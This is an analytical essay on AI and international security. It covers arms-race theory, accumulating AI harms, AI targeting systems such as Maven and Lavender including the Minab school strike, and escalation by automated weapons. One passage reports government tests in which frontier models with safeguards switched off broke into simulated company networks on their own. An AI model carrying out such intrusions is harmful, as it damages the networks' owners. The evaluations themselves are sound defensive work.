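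Someone could always reply that a superintelligent machine would find a way around each countermeasure. Fearon thinks sensible policy discussion becomes impossible if people may credit AI with any ability. He prefers to ask what would limit it. AI cannot break the laws of physics or predict a coin toss without the necessary information, and a brilliant weapon design still needs factories and trained soldiers. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it gives no reason to think a disarming strike is likely.

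Fearon also assesses Mitre's five problems. He considers wonder weapons and a sweeping shift of power too unlikely to justify an arms race or a preventive attack. He is more worried about amateurs gaining weapons of mass destruction and, to some extent, about instability. He says he has no considered view on AI that escapes human control. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments have cities to lose, and a machine might not. His argument therefore weakens the case for fearing a permanent monopoly but not the case for fearing a loss of control.

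### What leaders believe

Fearon describes what a careful government ought to conclude, while Karl Mueller, in the same volume, is more interested in what governments will actually believe. He argues that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives leaders a new reason to use force and they then decide that attacking is better than waiting. Both conditions depend on leaders' expectations, which may be wrong. Mueller mentions Japan, whose leaders went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, with disastrous results. Chinese leaders who expected to lose the AI race decisively might feel similarly desperate, even if Fearon is right that their nuclear weapons would keep them safe.

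Such leaders would also not need to attempt the disarming strike that Fearon thinks impossible, because they could instead hack a data centre, sabotage a power station or kill a few leading researchers. Mueller points out that some of these attacks would be cheap, and that threats of retaliation may not deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. A small attack could still grow into a large war if the victim discovered who was responsible.

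Mueller does not predict that this will happen. Wars between states are rare, and he sees no clear reason why deterrence should fail over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. He therefore advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate the military value of general AI, though companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to exaggerate it. Rendall and colleagues see a similar problem with talk of a race. China does not appear, at least publicly, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but it may feel forced to try if enough Americans insist that the race is already on.

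The sabotage proposal is hard to reconcile with Mueller's advice. It can restrain governments only if they believe a rival's AI project might threaten their survival, and that is the belief most likely to make them attack.

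## The view that the two dangers cannot be ranked separately

Anyone who ranks narrow AI above general AI, or the reverse, assumes that a government can tell the two dangers apart and deal with one before the other. Several writers doubt this. Some think the worst danger will come in the years between today's tools and general AI. Some think the race to build general AI will make narrow AI weapons more dangerous. Others fear that many smaller harms could combine into a disaster that nobody would foresee by studying each one alone.

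### The wait for general AI

In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the wait for general AI, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone", is more dangerous than general AI itself. She expects full general AI to be 15 to 30 years away. Until then, governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what would provoke them. AI-driven disinformation, cyberattacks and surveillance, none of which requires general AI, add to the confusion. Kreps compares this period to 1945–1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

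Kreps therefore wants general AI to arrive sooner, as long as states can follow each other's progress. Developers could keep their code and data secret but would publish test results and reveal roughly how much computing power they use. She hopes that general AI would then help to prevent wars by improving forecasts. Suppose A's leaders plan to blockade B and expect B to back down. A good forecasting system might warn them that B would probably fight, because its government would fall if it gave way. If B's leaders used a similar system, both sides would at least start from similar estimates. Kreps imagines governments and companies building their own systems and agreeing on common ways to test them, rather than the United Nations running one.

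Kreps raises objections to her own proposal. Development could produce many secret "almost-AGIs" that share no standards and fail in unpredictable ways. Governments that relied on the same system could share its mistakes, and an invented fact could pass through several stages of a decision before anyone noticed. She replies that states could monitor each other's computing power and energy use, audit hardware, and agree in advance how to respond to system errors. She accepts that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Brundage reaches the opposite conclusion about speed because he thinks racing makes companies and countries neglect safety.

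Most of the benefit in Kreps's proposal comes from openness, and speed may make openness harder because a government that believes it is in a race has more reason to hide what it has. Her historical example also does little to support going faster, since the crises of the early Cold War happened while both sides were quickly building up their nuclear forces. And if general AI is only a year or two away, going faster cannot shorten the wait by much.

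### How a race to general AI could affect narrow weapons

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) connect the two dangers through racing, which they define as developing AI mainly to reach general AI before anyone else. They accept, for the sake of argument, that general AI is feasible soon and could let the winner dominate everyone else, but still conclude that racing is a bad choice for the country that does it.

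One of their reasons is that general AI could speed up science, including the research behind narrow military tools. They describe several ways such tools could weaken nuclear deterrence. Swarms of small autonomous drones could do great damage without clearly justifying a nuclear response, until the victim used or threatened force to stop them. AI that analyses intelligence could expose submarines and missile launchers, or seem to. Software that helps commanders decide could leave them less time to notice a mistake or telephone the other side.

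A race would also leave less time for agreements. Negotiations and legislation are slow, and better AI can speed them up only so much. Suppose two countries need six years to agree on limits for submarine-hunting software that would take eight years to perfect. If a race doubles the speed of development, the software will be ready after four years, two years before the agreement.

They use a simple game to explain why countries might race anyway. If countries A and B both hold back, each scores 3. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. If both race, each scores 2. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when both countries race, the risks reduce each one's score from 2 to 1.

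That change alone does not make holding back the better choice, because 1 is still more than 0. Their case also depends on the claims that a lead in AI may not bring dominance and that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race. If B will hold back only as long as A does, A is choosing between 3 and 1, and should hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how much general AI would speed up narrow weapons, and some of these weapons improve without it, as Ukraine's drones did in response to jamming. Slowing the race would therefore reduce only part of the narrow danger. If the race does increase both dangers, that is also a reason to deal with general AI first, since one policy would then help with both.

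### Smaller harms that add up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as the death of at least 100 million people or something comparably bad. Making AI reliably do what its makers intend would directly remove only one of them, a takeover by AI with harmful goals. Another of the five is a gradual breakdown of society, an idea they take partly from Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

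Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most discussion concerns what she calls decisive risks, in which a superintelligent machine causes one sudden disaster. She argues that there are also accumulative risks, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society over time until an event it could once have survived causes it to collapse.

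Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Constant surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets collapse and riots begin. People who no longer trust the news or their governments cannot work together to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

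The argument depends on one failure making others more likely. Suppose that power, banking and the news each have a 10% chance of breaking down each year. If the breakdowns are independent, all three will fail in the same year about once in a thousand years. If a power failure raises the chance of each of the others to 50%, that rises to about once in 40 years. Three specialists who each studied one system could estimate its risk correctly and still miss the danger of all three failing together. A narrow tool that looks harmless when judged alone may therefore deserve more attention than its direct damage suggests.

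Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is weaker evidence that a collapse could be irreversible, because most of what it disrupted later recovered. Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact. Kasirzadeh thinks this is a reason to monitor them, much as financial regulators look for risks that spread between banks. Her scenario shows how the harms could be connected, but she does not estimate how likely a collapse is or say at what point the damage would become irreversible. She calls for simulations to develop the idea further.

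Kasirzadeh treats the two kinds of risk as different problems. For superintelligence, she recommends central controls and international monitoring, as with nuclear weapons. For accumulating harms, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. She asks researchers to give both risks equal attention.

### Is general AI a threshold at all?

Other researchers had already questioned a similar division between near-term and long-term risks. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that these labels were ambiguous and hid what people really disagreed about, and proposed describing research along four dimensions. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a similar case in 2019. The labels fit military AI especially badly. A summary of Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* places effects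 on international security among the long-term issues, but in 2017 the Pentagon had already started a project to search drone footage with AI.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and deny that general AI is a meaningful threshold. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast it with the first nuclear weapons, which anyone could recognise from the explosion and which changed world politics at once. They expect no such moment for general AI. They think AI will spread about as slowly as electricity and computers, which companies and governments took decades to use fully. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, since a model that can plan a military campaign cannot command an army unless somebody puts it in charge.

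If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a government cannot sort AI dangers into those that come before general AI and those that come after. They still rank some dangers above others in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals speculative, and consider mass surveillance, rising inequality and the loss of social trust far more important. This resembles Kasirzadeh's concern with accumulating harms, but they doubt that such harms would threaten humanity's survival. They agree that military AI is a concern but leave it out of the essay, so their conclusions apply to international security only indirectly.

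Critics accept parts of this account but draw different conclusions. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a technology can have gradual effects at first without being ordinary. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI will change the job market slowly but worries more about its dangers, because models can develop abilities their makers did not foresee.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in May 2026 in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, another essay for the Knight Institute. They explained that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since an attacker does not have to retrain a workforce or wait for regulators. The danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They accept that AI hacking might help attackers more, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended.

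### A general-purpose model inside a targeting tool

Even if general AI arrives suddenly, armies will have to connect it to other systems. Dumbacher (2025) argues in *The Path of Most Resistance* that general AI would be an information technology, like the internet, and could have a military effect only through hardware or infrastructure such as fighter jets and water plants. On this view, the dangers of general AI would often come from tools that resemble today's narrow AI.

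The US military has already combined narrow and general AI. Its 2017 project, Maven, used AI for the narrow task of looking for militants' hideouts in drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven gained a general-purpose model in late 2024, when Anthropic's Claude became part of the software that US forces later used to help choose targets in Iran. Anthropic has since lost its military work in a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models, and OpenAI and other companies have replaced it.

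Judged by the job it does, Maven is a narrow tool, but it now depends on companies that are trying to build general AI. Khlaaf and colleagues warned in 2024 that armies might use general-purpose models as Israel had used its specialised targeting systems, and by the end of that year Maven included such a model. When such a tool makes a mistake, people who worry about narrow AI and people who worry about general-purpose models can both cite it as evidence. Klare describes the combined system, so his account does not show how much of the danger comes from Claude.

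### Hacking as a test of the distinction

Hacking is a more direct test of the distinction between narrow and general AI, because much of the new ability comes from the general-purpose model itself. Narrow programs have long been better than unaided people at searching software for weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these programs were freely available and that defenders learned to use them. But finding a weakness is only one part of an attack. To take over a company's network, a hacker may have to explore it, steal passwords, move from one machine to another and change plans when something fails. A system that can do all of this needs a wider range of skills than a program that only searches for weaknesses.

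In 2026, general-purpose models began to manage it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April, was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network was small and poorly defended, and nobody was trying to stop the intruder.

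Other models soon made similar progress. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks, which suggested that the gains were not limited to one company. The security firm Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that this later OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

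The institute then built a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers had reviewed the network's security and had not planted any way to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The result therefore shows what the model can do under favourable conditions, but not that a member of the public could use it to break into a well-guarded company.

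Real attacks have increased more recently. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing weaknesses at a record rate but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers were combining software made for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at lower cost.

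This evidence supports part of the argument for putting narrow AI first. General-purpose models became dangerously good at hacking while people were still arguing about whether general AI had arrived, as Transformer's essay on uneven progress would suggest. A government that waited for machines to match people at everything would have prepared too late.

The same evidence weakens the claim that narrow dangers require fewer assumptions about technology. Predicting the rise in AI hacking required predicting how fast general-purpose models would improve, which people who worry about general AI also try to do. Khlaaf and colleagues complained that rules for the largest models would miss small military programs. But in hacking, the largest models have made the sharpest progress, and attackers can already download cheaper ones.

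The argument about drones holds up better, because an autonomous drone can run on a modest computer and an army can make its drones more autonomous without waiting for better chatbots. Losing control of a superintelligent machine also remains a separate concern, since a face-recognition camera will not escape its makers' control. A government can still compare those two dangers and decide which deserves more effort.

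Hacking is harder to place, and its effect on relations between states is still unclear. The NCSC, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks but thinks it is unlikely to change what the attackers want. A state that already intends to disable a rival's power grid may therefore find it easier to do so. Tests of how well a model breaks into a network cannot show how a government would respond if a rival used that model against it.

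## AI targeting tools: do they make war deadlier, likelier or neither?

The hacking results come from simulated networks, but armies have used AI to find targets in real wars since at least 2017. Critics say these tools increase civilian deaths, and some also say they make wars between states more likely to start or spread. Most of the evidence concerns civilian deaths and does not necessarily support the claim about war between states.

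### From sensor to strike

Soldiers call the steps from finding a target to destroying it the kill chain. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, Airwars, a London-based group that records civilian harm in war, follows an invented case through these steps. The case involves technology that advanced armies already have.

In the story, an army at war with its neighbour starts by using software to scan satellite images of an enemy town. In one month, the software flags 12 sites with unusual activity. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks have been coming and going. The army then logs every phone that enters the centre.

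Object-recognition software searches the pictures. Engineers train it on images that people have labelled, so that it can mark shapes in new footage as trucks or people, for example. It usually scores each guess, and the operator sets the minimum score for an alert. A low threshold finds more real trucks but also more sheds that look like trucks. The Pentagon's Project Maven began with software of this kind. According to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Bloomberg published those figures in 2024, so the current version may do better.

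The army then combines its sources in the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this spared commanders from consulting eight or nine separate systems.

Armies can also use combined data to classify people. In the Airwars story, software matches one of the phones to a 30-year-old man called Christo. It rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, based on his social media posts, his calls and his trips past a military base. It classes anyone who scores seven or more as an enemy.

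Maven has included a general-purpose model since late 2024. Commanders using the system can ask for a type of target, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and the software ranks the results by strategic importance. It also suggests which unit should attack and with what weapon.

A human then has to approve the target. The analyst handling Christo's case has three minutes. She cannot read the local dialect and has to trust a machine translation of his messages, one of which seems to contain the words "launching soon". She looks at only some of the evidence before confirming the score. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor quoted in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, warns that people who use such systems eventually stop assessing the target themselves.

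After a strike, Maven can analyze the damage reports and within minutes produce a new target list for the next one. A person still decides whether to attack, so Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon.

### How quickly people have to check

According to the White House, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The targets included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defences. That is about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes.

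Many people can review targets at once, so each target could have had more than four minutes of attention. If 20 officers each spent ten hours a day on reviews, they could give each of 342 targets about 35 minutes. But on the first day, the software suggested roughly 1,000 targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The same officers would have had 12 minutes for each, or six if two people had to check every target. Planners can prepare some targets before a war, when they have more time, but they have to find replacements during the fighting.

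At this scale, even a low error rate does a lot of damage. If, for example, 1% of the 13,000 targets were mistakes, US forces hit 130 wrong places. The Pentagon has not published a real error rate. The White House said every target was a legitimate military one, but the *New York Times* and other news organisations reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

Haste can also make reviewers miss a larger share of mistakes. Imagine that software proposes 100 targets a day, of which five are wrong, and that reviewers catch four of the five. The army then asks the same reviewers to handle 300 targets a day. The software now makes 15 mistakes, and the hurried reviewers catch only six, so nine get through instead of one. Tripling the number of targets has led to nine times as many wrong strikes, even though the software is as accurate as before.

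Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House fears that approval could become "a mere formality". But Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East, said in March that AI sifts through vast amounts of data in seconds, so leaders can make better decisions faster than the enemy can react.

### The school in Minab

The deadliest known American targeting error of the war happened on its first day. Bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40 a.m. By the time the news reached the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, hundreds of pupils were probably inside. Teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That morning two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds.

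Death counts differ. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives the same total, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

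The building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and the school gained three public entrances. It had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and was recognizable as a school in recent public satellite images.

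According to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised by The Decoder, an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, but nobody had linked that tool to the official target database. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Officials reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

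The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the Defense Intelligence Agency had given Central Command outdated data, which officers there used to set the coordinates for the strike. By then, a military inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible, although President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame.

In July CNN cited sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's report, as carried by the broadcaster KEYT, describes a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

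Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional step in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether anyone ordered it for the school.

### Was AI to blame?

Officials at first told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistaken strike on a school in Iran, which they put down to human error in wartime. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign.

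In September Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had attributed the strike on an Iranian school to flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The inquiry is unpublished, and Bloomberg relied on officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report, but its headline makes AI sound like the main cause.

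The investigators' complaint about AI was that some Central Command staff had assumed Maven would flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence on possible targets, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an account of the September report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

The early and late accounts are compatible. People left the old entry in the database, and people ignored the warnings, but staff who believed the software would catch such errors had less reason to look for them. If that is what happened, Maven contributed to the disaster without malfunctioning, because its users trusted it to do a job its maker says it did not do.

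It is still unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it or only displayed it. Klare cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school was on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but he too considers AI's role unclear. A slower process might not have saved the school, since officials had missed the building's change of use in several earlier reviews. But the rush helps to explain why commanders bypassed the warnings.

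Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require of an attacker. That criticism applies whether a person or a program chose the target.

In July, senators complained in a letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that Congress had still not received the full report, which investigators had reportedly submitted in April. They also asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent another such strike. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections.

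### Somalia before and after Maven

One disaster cannot show whether AI increases civilian harm on average. A good test would compare many strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so researchers have had to look for rougher comparisons.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, made one for Airwars and the news site The Intercept. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the US military brought Maven to an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with its records for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports the results:

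| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from more strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. The rise in deaths per strike is less certain, because only about nine strikes in the earlier period harmed civilians. With so few cases, the difference between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 strikes harming civilians could easily be chance.

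The rise in strikes is too large to be chance, but Maven may not have caused it. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Both changes would probably have increased strikes and civilian deaths even without AI.

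The rules were loosened about nine months before Maven arrived, so the stricter ones applied for most of the "before" period and none of the "after" period. Comparing only the nine months on either side of December 2017 would come closer to isolating Maven's effect, but it would leave few strikes to compare. Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample.

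The study therefore does not show that Maven killed more civilians. But it is evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, because a large improvement should have lowered the toll per strike unless the looser rules cancelled it out.

Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat later told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never published the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander could not tell from the detection who was inside.

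### Lavender and Gospel

More is known about how people have used such tools in Israel's war in Gaza, though much of the detail comes from anonymous officers. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender rates people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 in one day, half of which the army attacked.

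In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six intelligence officers, who said that the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. According to the officers, they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also said that the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a single junior militant.

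If the 10% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have worked through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five 40-hour weeks.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law. Outsiders cannot fully check either account. Both could be partly true if the rules required careful verification but officers under pressure skipped it.

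A program that rates a whole population can flag more civilians than fighters even when it is quite accurate, because most of the people it rates are civilians. In a town with 200 fighters and 9,800 civilian adults, a program that correctly flags 90% of the fighters will find 180 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the civilians, it will add 490 of them, and they will make up 73% of its list. A reviewer who assumes that a 5% error rate makes 95% of the names correct will approve far too many names.

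Some of the reported harm in Gaza came from a human decision that would be just as deadly without AI. A commander sets a limit on how many bystanders an attack may kill, and software affects how many attacks the army carries out under that limit. With a limit of 15, ten attacks could kill up to 150 bystanders and a thousand could kill up to 15,000.

### The case for faster targeting

Defenders of these tools argue that well-informed strikes spare civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and to protecting civilians when wars happen. The claim about civilians deserves to be taken seriously, because human targeting was never very good.

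Software might have stopped the strike on the Minab school by combining two sources. The wrong information was in a database that people had to update by hand, and the correct information was in a tool that nobody had connected to it. Some targeting experts want a program to compare proposed targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would be cheap, and information about the school had been online for years. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and The Decoder describes the initiative as a step in that direction.

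The military also lacks people who can do this work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Software may be better than no analyst, but that does not make it better than a trained one.

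Speed could also shorten a war if the number of targets stays the same. An army that hits 342 targets a day needs 38 days to hit 13,000, while one that hits 100 a day needs 130 days. Civilians would spend fewer weeks without power or medicine. But Maven produces new target lists as damage reports come in, and the Gospel turned a shortage of targets in Gaza into a surplus, so an army may attack more targets.

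How commanders use the time they save is therefore crucial. If software cuts the work on a target from four hours to one, a team that used to prepare 20 targets a day can either prepare 80, or still prepare 20 and spend the other three hours on each looking for civilians. The reports from Iran and Gaza suggest that armies have mostly chosen more targets. Commanders could choose differently with the same software, but in wartime they have strong reasons to prefer speed.

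### From deadlier wars to likelier ones

None of these cases shows that targeting tools caused a war between states. In Somalia and Gaza, the armies were fighting armed groups. The United States did go to war with another state, Iran, but the evidence concerns how its forces chose targets once the war had begun. The Minab strike, which killed children, came later on the day the war started. There is no public evidence that having Maven persuaded American leaders to attack.

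A similar mistake might matter more in a confrontation that had not yet become a war, or if it hit a country outside the fighting. Something like this happened without AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said that its intelligence services had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav military office and that their databases did not have its correct location. Many people in China did not believe this, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, but the two governments did not go to war. Targeting tools that multiply the number of strikes would create more opportunities for such accidents, though the Belgrade case suggests that they need not lead to war.

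Faster targeting might also encourage the belief in a quick victory that Jervis blamed for the outbreak of war in 1914. A government that sees 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days may conclude that it could disable its own rival as quickly. The strikes are weak evidence for that, since most states could not match American air power even if they bought the same software.

Suppose a country has 200 mobile missile launchers. If its enemy can find and destroy five a day, they will last 40 days, and the country's leaders will have time to negotiate. If AI raises that to 50 a day, the launchers will last four days, and the leaders will have a reason to fire early. The same speed could also discourage them from starting a war, which is the deterrence that Palantir claims. The record from Iran, Gaza and Somalia doesn't show which effect is stronger.

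Much depends on how well the software finds launchers that crews are trying to hide. Pentagon data put Maven's accuracy below 30% in poor conditions, which suggests that many launchers would survive, though better cameras and models could change that. But as with the rumoured submarine-hunting software, the rival's leaders would have to act on their fears for war to become likelier.

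## Automated weapons and advice in a crisis: do they raise the risk of escalation?

Targeting tools mostly affect wars that have already started. Other military uses of AI could widen a war or turn a confrontation between nuclear powers into one, and the debate centers on three of them. Armed drones and boats on both sides could respond to each other faster than leaders can step in. Software that issues warnings or recommends actions could leave leaders less time to think. Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles could convince a nuclear state that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and tempt it to fire first. All of this could happen without general AI.

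### When machines answer machines

Suppose countries A and B patrol a disputed strait with armed boats that are allowed to return fire without human approval. A sensor on one of A's boats mistakes a flare for a shot, and the boat fires. B's boats reply two seconds later, and the two sides keep exchanging fire every two seconds. Within 20 seconds the fleets have fired a total of ten times, and neither admiral has made a call. By the time the leaders hear about it, both countries have lost boats, and B's records correctly show that A fired first.

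Something similar has happened on the stock market. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons, cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. Prices regained most of the loss that afternoon, partly because a rule at a Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. No outside body can pause two rival navies, so they would have to agree on such a rule before a clash.

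Automated weapons have already made fatal mistakes in war. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The victims were on the same side, so nobody returned fire. No publicly known war has started or spread because two automated forces reacted to each other.

The war in Ukraine is the closest there is to a test of automated weapons, but people still choose most of the targets there. Writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in March 2025, Kateryna Bondar described the usual arrangement, in which a pilot picks a target on a screen and software locks on and steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the signal. She reported that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The software finishes an attack that a person has begun,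 which is very different from two fleets firing on each other without human decisions. Jamming does not always lead to more autonomy, because both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block and which leaves the pilot in control until impact.

### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

Part of Simmons-Edler and colleagues' case against autonomous weapons assumes that clashes between machines will escalate, and experiments could test that assumption.

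The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this with wargames, in which players make decisions for a government in an invented conflict. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals had to respond after an enemy shot down one of their aircraft, which was a drone for some groups and a crewed plane for others. The groups that lost a drone retaliated with less force, and a separate survey experiment supported the finding.

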